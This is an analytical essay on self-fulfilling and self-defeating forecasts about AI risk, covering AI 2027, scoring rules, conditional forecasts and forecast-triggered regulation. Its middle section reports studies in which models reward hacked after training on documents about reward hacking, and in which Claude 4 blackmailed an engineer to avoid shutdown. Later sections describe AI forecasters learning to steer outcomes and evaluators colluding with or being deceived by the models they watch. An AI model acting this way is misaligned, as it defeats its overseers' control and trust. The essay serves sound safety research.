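Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Americans alone spent roughly $100 billion on repairs, and few systems failed.

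Italy and Russia started their Y2K repairs late and spent far less than the United States, yet they had no wave of failures either. This is the best evidence that people overstated the danger, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. Both countries relied less on computers than the United States did, and much of their software came from companies that had already repaired it. Engineers who started late could also copy other people's repairs and concentrate on the most important systems.

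Engineers had more direct evidence, because they could set a test computer's clock forward to 2000 and see whether it failed, and some did. They also missed a few faults. In Sheffield, a date error in a hospital computer went unnoticed for months, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. The repairs prevented a good deal of trouble, but the predictions of general collapse were probably exaggerated.

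Programmers can test software for date bugs by setting a computer's clock forward, but no equivalent test exists for an AI catastrophe. Developers can test a model in a simulated company or computer network, but they can't test how a whole society would respond to a more capable system that doesn't exist yet. The disagreement about AI risk is partly about that response.

### Why one group says 20% and another 0.12%

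*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that forecasters give such different figures for AI risk partly because they assume different responses without saying so. One forecaster might assume strict regulation and heavy spending on safety while another assumes neither, yet each reports only a single number.

One study offers a partial test. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk for an adversarial collaboration. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists. They read each other's arguments, debated online and in video calls, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project,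 and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
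| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Two months of argument hardly changed either group's views. Each group could summarise the other's position well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. The best short-term question was whether testers would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average.

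The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the gap is wider than it would be between typical forecasters. It is still useful for finding out where people's views on AI risk differ.

Assumptions about society's response seem to affect forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three cited growing government and public attention to AI as a reason. One went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and admitted to having mostly left it out before, an omission that is a small example of sleepwalk bias. Another went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely.

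But a forecaster who halves 20% still has 10%, which is more than eighty times the sceptics' 0.12%. Society's response alone could explain the gap only if the groups held very extreme views about it, and neither group argued for anything like that. Suppose they agreed that the risk was 20% if society did nothing and 0.1% if it responded well. To reach their forecasts, the sceptics would have to be 99.9% sure of a good response, and the concerned group would have to be certain that there would be none.

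The other disagreements look larger. The institute lists how soon AI will far surpass people in every field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The groups expected AI to match most human thinking in the same century, so they differed mainly over what would happen afterwards and how fast.

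In the study, the two groups never estimated the risk under the same stated response, such as no new safety rules before 2040. If doing so brought their estimates much closer, unstated assumptions about the response would explain more of the gap than these figures suggest.

### Forecasts that start a race

Suppose two AI developers each plan to test a new model for six months before release, but each would cut testing to two months if it expected the other to release first. A respected analyst then predicts that one of them will release within three months. Its rival cuts its tests, the first company finds out and does the same, and both models are out in two months. The forecast comes true although neither company had planned to hurry. As with the shared safety standard and its S-shaped response, a forecast that both would take six months might also have come true.

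Forecasts have more influence in a race when the competitors can't observe each other. A company can see a rival's product once it is on sale, but has to guess what the rival is training. Governments have the same difficulty with foreign laboratories.

The Cold War is a mixed example. In the late 1950s, American intelligence officials forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States built about a thousand missiles anyway, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had about as many. The forecast helped justify a build-up that the Soviets then matched, but the Americans kept building after they knew it was wrong, so they must have had other reasons too.

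### The influence of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast of an AI race. In its story, an American company and the US government are afraid of losing their lead to China, and a committee must eventually decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee votes to keep racing and AI kills everyone, while in the other it chooses to slow down and humanity flourishes.

The people who wrote the scenario wanted it to be accurate, but also to be widely read. According to *Powerful Predictions*, they promoted it through a popular blog, podcasts, social media and a striking website. They said it was a forecast, not a recommendation, and that they hoped it wouldn't come true.

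Vice President JD Vance is its best-documented reader in government. He discussed it with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Vance had already called for American leadership in AI in a speech in Paris that February, two months before *AI 2027* came out, so his worry about a race doesn't seem to have come from the scenario. Reading it doesn't seem to have ended that worry either, even though the racing ending is the one in which everybody dies.

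Little other documentary evidence shows that AI forecasts influence policy. A search described in *Powerful Predictions* found only three explicit references to Epoch AI's research in policy documents, from the British government, the European Union and the Netherlands. Officials can use a forecast without citing it, so the real number of uses is probably higher.

Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, criticised *AI 2027* soon after it appeared. In an interview published as Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she objects that its single smooth story and display of forecasting credentials make the outcome seem inevitable, and that readers learn little about where their own decisions could change it. In the scenario, the fate of the world depends on a few committee votes. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario discouraging. She compares the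 forecast to venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts the money that makes it succeed. *Hyperstition* quotes a stronger version of her complaint, that hiding the points where people could act makes the frightening outcome more likely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, replied to her online. By her account, he said the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. Recommendations would come later, he said, and would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. He also thought a broad public debate was safer than leaving the matter to a few powerful people.

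His last point is the strongest. Executives and officials were already thinking about a race, and keeping the public out of the discussion wouldn't have stopped them. The claim that the scenario would have little influence is harder to accept, given how hard its authors worked to spread it and who read it. Huang asked why they hadn't waited to publish the scenario together with their recommendations. Their proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 came out fifteen months after the scenario, and many of the scenario's readers will never have seen the proposal.

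Nobody has measured whether *AI 2027* made anyone race. Researchers could get some evidence by giving some AI company staff the scenario and others the same forecasts with a list of decisions that could change the outcome, then asking both groups what they would do if a rival pulled ahead. Until someone tries this, the claims that the scenario encourages racing and that it encourages caution are both plausible but unproven.

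### AI models trained on predictions about AI

Forecasts about AI can also affect their outcomes without persuading any human reader. Language models learn from internet text that includes stories and warnings about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. When developers later train a model to act as an assistant, it might draw on those descriptions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment".

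*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (January 2025), describes an early experiment on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. The researchers trained a model on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no demonstrations of it. The model then reward hacked more or less often, depending on what the documents said. The researchers described the work as preliminary.

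In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They trained four versions of a small language model on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), changing only what the text said about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI removed. The last two learned from ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, which showed AI systems behaving badly in dangerous situations for one version and well for the other.

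They then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one based on *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers had written artificial documents about the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks, to see whether the effects would spread.

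| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect, and none on the textbook questions. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so 45% and 51% both show only a weak tendency in either direction. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which spread to new questions. Removing text about AI also helped, but that took out nearly everything on the subject, not just the gloomy predictions.

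Before releasing a model, companies also train it to be a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. After Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this and told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model that had seen extra bad examples throughout its training now did better than the ordinary one. Bad examples added only near the end could have a lasting harmful effect. *Alignment Pretraining*, a summary the researchers posted on a forum, adds that later training on harmless material pushed models partway back towards their earlier behaviour.

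The experiment has clear limits. The models were far smaller than commercial ones and only chose between two written answers. The researchers trained each version once and didn't use the extensive reinforcement learning that is now standard. The artificial text made up one per cent of the training text, which is about 5.5 billion tokens, or as much as some 50,000 books. A single forecast is tiny in comparison, so *AI 2027* by itself can't have had an effect like this.

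Anthropic has found something similar in its own models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations, so that when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from internet text about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. As evidence, the paper reports that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

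In public, Anthropic put more of the blame on the internet. It wrote on X that the behaviour originally came from text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself (Euronews, 2026). The two explanations are compatible, since the text could have supplied the behaviour and the gap could have allowed it to persist. But Kutasov and colleagues think the model learned it mostly from science fiction, which would exist even if nobody forecast AI risk.

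The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that its scenario could do much harm this way. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it argues that post-training shapes a model's behaviour far more than internet text does, and points out that Claude 4 mostly acts like the helpful assistant it was trained to be rather than like the Terminator. Claude 4 is an awkward example, given its behaviour in the blackmail tests, but Anthropic's results largely support the argument. Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas cut its average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests from 22% to about 1%.

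Training on reassuring documents has limits too. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting flaws in tests as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find the flaws. They hoped that a model which learned to exploit tests wouldn't then misbehave more widely, but it did. Tice and colleagues also failed to prevent this kind of spread.

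*Consider keeping your threat models private* proposes that people stop publishing highly novel or especially catastrophic ideas about what AI might do, while sharing other work freely. That seems reasonable for a detailed plan that a model could follow, but it is a poor argument for withholding an ordinary risk forecast. People can't respond to a warning they haven't seen, and developers can remove documents from their training data or add better ones.

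### Cybercrime

Smaller harms happen often enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. The LEAP panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI errors in essential services such as power and water.

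Forecasts of cybercrime losses are even easier to score, because the FBI publishes a figure every year. Victims reported losing $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with a simple projection in which losses keep growing by about 27% a year, the average rate from 2022 to 2025.

| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | If recent growth continues |
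|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

By 2031 even the forecast for rapid progress is well below the trend. The experts may be right to expect slower growth, since three years is a short record and few quantities keep growing at 27%. But many forecasters of AI revenue and capabilities also expected slower growth and were wrong. Figures from the next few years will start to show whether this forecast is more accurate.

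A yearly total measures AI's contribution only roughly, because it includes ordinary fraud. Each of the two forecasts also assumes a different course of AI development up to 2030, so people can score only the one whose condition comes true. Questions about particular types of attack, or about separate industries and countries, would give more evidence sooner.

Warnings change cyber defences, though often too slowly. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows, and England's health service twice sent its organisations alerts to install it. In May a program called WannaCry used the flaw to lock computers around the world. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, many of which hadn't installed the fix. The warning was specific, and acting on it would have cost little compared with the damage. A general forecast that AI will increase cybercrime gives a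 hospital much less to act on.

Criminals also respond to warnings. A published patch shows them where the flaw was, so they can attack anyone who is slow to install it, and AI tools help them do this faster. If large companies improve their defences, criminals may move on to smaller companies. A warning can therefore reduce losses for the people who act on it by much more than it reduces total losses.

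Total losses probably respond only mildly to forecasts from one year to the next, because millions of victims and criminals decide separately and most never see a forecast. However, the FBI's figures include only the losses that people report. A publicity campaign about fraud might prevent some crimes and also persuade more victims to come forward, so the official total could rise while real losses fell.

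## Rewording and scoring questions that respond to forecasts

A forecaster can sometimes stop her forecast from undermining itself by forecasting the risk separately for each possible decision. No single number was correct for the regulator who pauses any AI model with a published accident risk above 2%. But the forecaster can publish two numbers, 4% if the developer deploys the model and 0.5% if the regulator pauses it, and both are correct whether or not the regulator orders a pause.

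### One probability for each action

A set of probabilities like this, one for each action that people might take, is a conditional forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when such a forecast stays correct however people react. Let Y be the outcome, A the action and F the forecast. Their condition is

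P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

where "do(F)" means that somebody publishes F. In words, once we know which action people took, it makes no difference to the outcome which forecast they had read. The forecast may completely determine the action, but it must not affect the outcome in any other way.

Boeken and colleagues also proved that no weaker condition is enough if forecasters know only which things affect which. If the forecast can affect the outcome by any other means, people might respond in a way that makes every possible conditional forecast wrong.

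A forecast that is conditional on deployment can still change the risk in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose the developer reads that the risk is 4% if the model is deployed, adds a safeguard, and then releases the model with a risk of 3%. The condition was met, but the 4% was wrong. The forecaster can fix this by publishing separate forecasts for deployment with and without the safeguard. But she has to think of the safeguard beforehand, and each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of forecasts.

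Climate scientists have made forecasts conditional on emissions for decades. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected warming under five scenarios, from about 1.4°C by the end of the century with very rapid cuts in emissions to about 4.4°C if emissions roughly double by 2050. If the higher figure alarms governments into cutting emissions, it can still be correct, because it applies only if emissions double. The method works because a report affects the temperature almost entirely through emissions. If it also persuaded governments to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, the scenarios would have to cover that too.

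*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends the same practice for AI. A forecaster could then warn that disaster is likely if nobody responds, and still accurately forecast what will happen if people do. The difference between the two forecasts would show officials how much a response could reduce the risk. Readers could also tell from the wording which warnings assume that nobody responds.

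An insurer still needs a single number. If the regulator has a 60% chance of pausing the model, the overall risk is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 4% = 1.9%. Publishing either the 60% or the 4% may change the regulator's decision. The question therefore still responds to the forecast, but the conditional forecast confines that response to the regulator's decision.

### The branch that nobody takes

If the regulator pauses the model, nobody will find out whether the 4% was right. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right about the actions people may take after reading it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions they certainly won't take. Outcomes can test only observational correctness. If the forecaster had published 40% instead of 4%, the regulator would still have paused the model and her record would be the same.

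A decision-maker can test the forecasts for every possible action by choosing partly at random. In 2011 the computer scientist Yiling Chen and her colleagues showed that forecasters then do best by giving honest conditional forecasts, if the scoring adjusts for how unlikely each action was. Suppose the regulator pauses 95% of the models that look dangerous and lets a random 5% through. When a model gets through, the regulator multiplies the forecaster's score for deployment by 20, to make up for the 19 in 20 models whose deployment forecasts can't be scored.

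Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. A regulator who released one dangerous model in twenty to check a forecast would probably be fired. Taking the bad action less often reduces the harm, but learning anything then requires far more cases.

### Why a conditional probability can mislead

Suppose a regulator secretly tests new models, half of which are dangerous and half fairly safe. She can usually tell from the tests which kind a model is, and she bases her decision on that.

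| | Risk if deployed | Risk if paused | Share she pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 8% | 1% | 90% |
| Fairly safe models | 0.2% | 0.1% | 10% |

Most of the models the regulator pauses are dangerous, and their average risk after the pause is 0.91%. Most of the models she deploys are fairly safe, but a few dangerous ones raise their average risk to 0.98%. A forecaster who can't see the test results would therefore be right to publish a risk of 0.98% if a model is deployed and 0.91% if it is paused. The average risk would be 4.1% if she deployed every model and 0.55% if she paused every model, but an official who read the two forecasts might conclude that pausing achieves almost nothing.

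The two numbers are misleading because the regulator's decision is evidence about the danger, which also violates Boeken and colleagues' condition. If an alarming forecast makes her stricter and she pauses 99% of the dangerous models, the average risk of a deployed model falls from 0.98% to 0.29%, even though no model has become safer.

The forecaster can avoid both problems by estimating what would happen if somebody imposed the action regardless of the test results. Statisticians write this as P(Y | do(A)) and call it a causal quantity. In Alexander's political example, voters may elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after their victory wouldn't show that they caused it.

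Forecasters at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that many conditional forecasts can be combined into a causal one. They would add conditions for other likely causes, such as the state of the economy before the election and whether the country is at war, and then see whether the winner still makes a difference. Ten yes-or-no causes give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but takes an AI system fairly little compute. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the list leaves out an important cause, such as a secret test result.

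Companies already sell both kinds of forecast. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a tool that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition. FutureSearch recommends a separate tool for choices that the customer controls. It tells customers that if the forecasts with and without the condition are nearly identical, the condition doesn't bear on the outcome. But as the regulator's 0.98% and 0.91% show, nearly identical forecasts aren't evidence that an action has no effect.

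### Testing AI forecasters in a strategy game

In the tests Alexander describes, AI systems did worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what those were. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether the systems were better than an average intelligent person. A new benchmark should make this clearer within months.

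Causal forecasts are harder to test because only one version of history happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a computer game in which rival civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers can copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy, continue the game and score the forecasts for both versions.

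In two small pilots, the researchers turned one civilization's government into a republic or gave it 500 gold. Nine AI models forecast the changed games, with and without being told of the change. Being told improved every model's average score, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. In another pilot, the researchers added a condition that changed nothing to the questions for Claude Opus 4.5, and its Brier score was 0.165, compared with 0.169 for the ordinary question. When the condition was the real change of government, the score rose to 0.360, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The model evidently reacted to the content of the condition.

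Lee and colleagues have not yet released ordinary conditional questions, which would use games in which a civilization became a republic by itself. Without these, the game can't show whether AI systems confuse the two kinds of question. The computer-controlled civilizations also follow fixed rules and never read the forecasts, so the game can test whether a forecaster understands the effects of an action, but not whether she can account for the effects of her own forecast.

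The researchers plan to replay the same position many times with different random events, so that they could compare a forecast of 30% with how often the event happened across the replays rather than with a single outcome. Forecasters of one-off decisions in the real world will never be able to make that comparison.

### Short horizons, sealed forecasts and consistent forecasts

Some forecasters choose horizons too short for people to react to the forecast. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland, whose organisers chose short horizons because health measures not yet announced would hardly affect the numbers in that time. Most of next week's reported cases will be people who have already caught the virus.

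But a forecast that comes too late for anyone to change the outcome is a poor warning, and it may not show much skill either. In the American Covid-19 forecasts that Coroneo and colleagues studied, no team beat a simple statistical rule one week ahead. A suitable horizon also depends on how fast people can act, so it is much shorter for forecasts of a company's release date than for forecasts of the world's computing power.

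A forecaster can instead seal her forecast by giving it to a trustee who opens it only after the question has settled. The forecast then can't affect the outcome, so the usual scores reward honesty again. Nobody can use the forecast in the meantime, though, so sealing is sensible for finding out who forecasts well but not for warning people about a danger.

Researchers have proposed a compromise for AI systems that only make predictions, sometimes called oracles. People would usually read the system's forecast, but in a random 5% of cases nobody would, and only those cases would count towards its score. The system would have no reason to influence its readers, because the forecasts they read wouldn't affect its score. It would forecast what happens if nobody reads the forecast, which is often what a warning should describe. But its operators would have to leave about 5% of its warnings unread,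 including warnings about catastrophes.

Third, a forecaster who knows how her readers will react can publish a consistent forecast, such as the 40% chance that hackers will steal a company's model. But explaining the forecast may change how readers react. If managers learn that the 40% already allows for extra precautions, they may decide they need fewer.

### Scores that reward steering

The analyst forecasting the safety bill, where q = 0.1 + 0.8p, could improve her expected Brier score by steering the outcome. Splitting that score into two parts shows why:

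expected score = (q − p)² + q(1 − q)

The first part penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes uncertainty and is largest when the event has an even chance of happening.

| Published forecast | True chance afterwards | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.002 | 0.224 | 0.226 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.006 | 0.148 | 0.154 |
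| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

When a forecast can't affect the outcome, the second penalty is fixed and she can only reduce the first. Here she can reduce the second by making the bill's passage nearly certain, with very little loss of accuracy.

She has much less incentive to depart from the consistent forecast when forecasts are self-defeating. In the theft example, where q = 0.6 − 0.5p, the consistent forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.24. She gets the best possible expected score, 0.239, by publishing 42.5%, which lowers the true chance to 38.75%.

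Oesterheld and colleagues proved a limit on this distortion. For yes-or-no questions and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most the steepest slope of the response function times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the theft example, the slope is 0.5 and the distance is 7.5 points, so the limit is 3.75 points, which equals the gap above. If readers respond weakly, with a slope of only 0.05, the gap can't exceed 2.5 points for any forecast. Most forecasters have too little influence to gain enough from steering to justify the effort.

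A different scoring rule can help when forecasters influence the outcome. Chan built a simple class of rules that remove the incentive in a particular model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues later proved more generally that if the organiser of a contest knows how steeply the true chance can respond to the forecast, a rule for yes-or-no questions can make the best-scoring forecast as close to the true chance as the organiser wants. But under such a rule, a small error might cost the forecaster millions of dollars near 67% and only a few cents near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that every rule this accurate has such an imbalance, which grows exponentially as the organiser demands more accuracy. If several forecasts are consistent, the rule still gives the forecaster a reason to prefer the highest or the lowest.

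With three or more outcomes, some error remains that no proper scoring rule can rule out, however weakly people respond to the forecast. A question about which of three companies will release a model first is therefore harder to score safely than one about whether one company will release it by June.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random response functions for questions with five outcomes and computed the best-scoring forecast for each. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, which is about what you would get by overstating one outcome by 7 points and understating another by 7. The functions were artificial and the simulated forecaster knew them exactly, so the figure describes someone who can game the score perfectly more than it describes any real person.

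An AI system could come closer to that. Training on past questions doesn't reward steering, because the outcomes have already happened, but Hudson lists several ways a system might learn to steer anyway. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A company might keep whichever systems score best in use, and some might score well because they influence events. Or a system might learn from history to aim for good scores in general, and later be in a position to affect the outcome.

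The incentive disappears if a system reaches its forecast by revising it repeatedly, treating the true chance as fixed each time. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets can work similarly. When every trader has little influence on the price, none has a reason to steer it, so the price ends up close to a consistent forecast.

### Scoring conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts give the forecaster a new reason to misreport, because she can influence which action is taken. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose a government will fund whichever of two safety programmes looks more likely to succeed. The first has a true chance of 50% and the second 25%. If the forecaster reports these chances accurately, the government funds the first and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she instead reports 20% for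 the first, the government funds the second, so her expected score improves to about 0.19 and nobody ever tests the false forecast.

The regulator's forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the risk of deployment. Suppose a model has a 1% risk of an accident if deployed and 0.5% if paused, so honest forecasts would lead to its release. If she publishes 3% for deployment, the regulator pauses the model, and her expected score improves from about 0.010 to 0.005 because accidents are rarer after a pause and so easier to predict.

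Boeken and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Even if a forecast affects the outcome only through the action, no ordinary scoring rule rewards correct forecasts for every way people might choose their actions. For instance, if people picked an action with a predictable outcome only when the forecast contained a particular error, the forecaster would score better by making that error, even though the error concerns the action people take. Choosing actions at random helps only if the scores also account for how likely each action was.

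They offer two remedies. The first pays the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. If the government gains 1 when its programme succeeds and 0 when it fails, she gets the same. She then earns 0.5 on average if she is honest and 0.25 if she misleads the government. This alone wouldn't make her forecasts accurate, since any forecast that leads to the right choice would pay the same. So the government adds a bonus for accuracy, small enough that she could never gain more from it than she would lose from a worse decision.

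To do this, the government has to put a value on every outcome and know the smallest possible difference between its options. That may be feasible for a choice between two research programmes, but it is much harder when one outcome is a catastrophe. If the catastrophe ended civilization, no one could reward or penalize the forecaster afterwards.

The second remedy removes the penalty for uncertainty from the score. The organiser collects n cases with the same forecast and the same action and compares the forecast f with the share r in which the event happened:

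score = (r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

The last term corrects for luck, since even a perfect forecast won't match the observed share exactly. On average, an analyst who publishes 100% for many bills like the safety bill now scores 0.01, and one who publishes 50% scores 0. Lower is still better, so the consistent forecast of 50% gets the better score.

This works with two or more cases, but a small batch gives a very noisy score. A hospital has thousands of similar patients, whereas nobody has even two comparable decisions about whether to pause a leading AI model. Neither remedy lets forecasters check the forecast for the action nobody took.

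Hudson's remedy is to make two forecasters compete. Each gets her own accuracy score minus her rival's. If one steers the government towards an easier question, the question is easier for both, so she gains nothing. For each programme, the government uses the more optimistic of the two forecasts. If the first forecaster falsely gives the better programme 20% and her rival honestly gives it 50%, the government still funds it, and the first forecaster loses because she was less accurate.

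Hudson proved that the government then makes the best choice whenever neither forecaster can improve her score by changing her forecast. In a simple simulation, training AI models to compete this way prevented steering and could also remove steering they had already learned. The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. But real forecasters disagree because they know different things, and a government that always listened to the more hopeful one would often be too optimistic.

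### Letting a forecast trigger a pause

These difficulties matter for a proposal to base regulation on forecasts. Abaluck (2026) argues in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that a regulator who waits for a model to show dangerous abilities may act too late. He suggests that an outside agency run several AI forecasters, which he calls evaluators, inside every leading AI company. They would read the company's code, training records and research notes, and estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. If the risk crossed a set limit, the company would have to pause development while people carried out an audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

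In one of Abaluck's carefully worded examples, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to the public before June 2028 without certain protections against biological misuse. The outcome is an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with the model as a substantial cause. Because the condition covers the safeguards as well as the release, it removes another way a forecast could affect the outcome.

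The plan needs the conditional wording. A forecast of the overall risk, like a market price, could be low only because people expected the regulator to act. If the forecast is instead conditional on the company continuing, it stays high during the pause until the danger itself falls. For the same reason, the evaluators should be wary of the public market prices that Abaluck wants them to use, unless those prices are conditional on deployment.

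Companies will respond to the forecasts too. If they become more cautious, Abaluck regards that as a success, and the evaluators can revise their numbers. He proposes punishing companies that hide information with heavy fines, by suspending their permission to train models, and in some cases by prosecution. He concedes that the AI models themselves might hide code from the evaluators and that nobody can entirely prevent this.

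The harder problem is that forecasts that trigger a pause can't be tested. If the limit is 2%, we can check forecasts below 2% against outcomes, but we can't check whether the regulator had good reasons to stop companies. Abaluck would first test the evaluators on events that happen more often, such as release dates, security incidents and how much a new model can speed up the training of another. These tests are worth doing, but an evaluator that predicts release dates well may still predict biological attacks badly. Forecasts that are accurate on average can also be poor at predicting disasters. In the Freeciv game, models gave a one-in-ten chance that a civilization's treasury would fall below a certain level, but at the longest horizons this happened about half the time.

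Like the regulator's forecaster, evaluators rewarded for accuracy would have a slight incentive to cause pauses. Abaluck wants several evaluators of different origins so that they are less likely to collude with the models they watch. Scoring them against one another, as Hudson suggests, would also reduce their incentive to cause pauses, but only if the regulator combined their forecasts using a suitable rule.

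Abaluck acknowledges that a forecast of the risk if a company continues doesn't show which response would reduce that risk. He still prefers it to a forecast of the risk under a regulation, because a regulation's effect depends heavily on its details. That is a reasonable choice for an alarm, which is meant to get people to look into the risk. It is a weaker basis for a long pause, which requires evidence that pausing would reduce the risk by more than, say, a new safeguard would. Abaluck leaves the choice of a risk limit for later work, saying only that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would require immediate action. Nobody's record on rare events is good enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, so a limit in that range would make the decision depend on differences that no one can check.

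A trial with sealed forecasts would avoid part of the testing problem. For a year, the evaluators could make forecasts that nobody at the companies or the agency would see, so no forecast would cause a pause. The agency could then check the high forecasts along with the low ones. But someone would have to decide beforehand what the trustee should do if an evaluator put the chance of a disaster at 10%. The trustee could open that forecast and warn the agency, which would lose the trial its most informative case, or keep it sealed and leave everyone without the warning.
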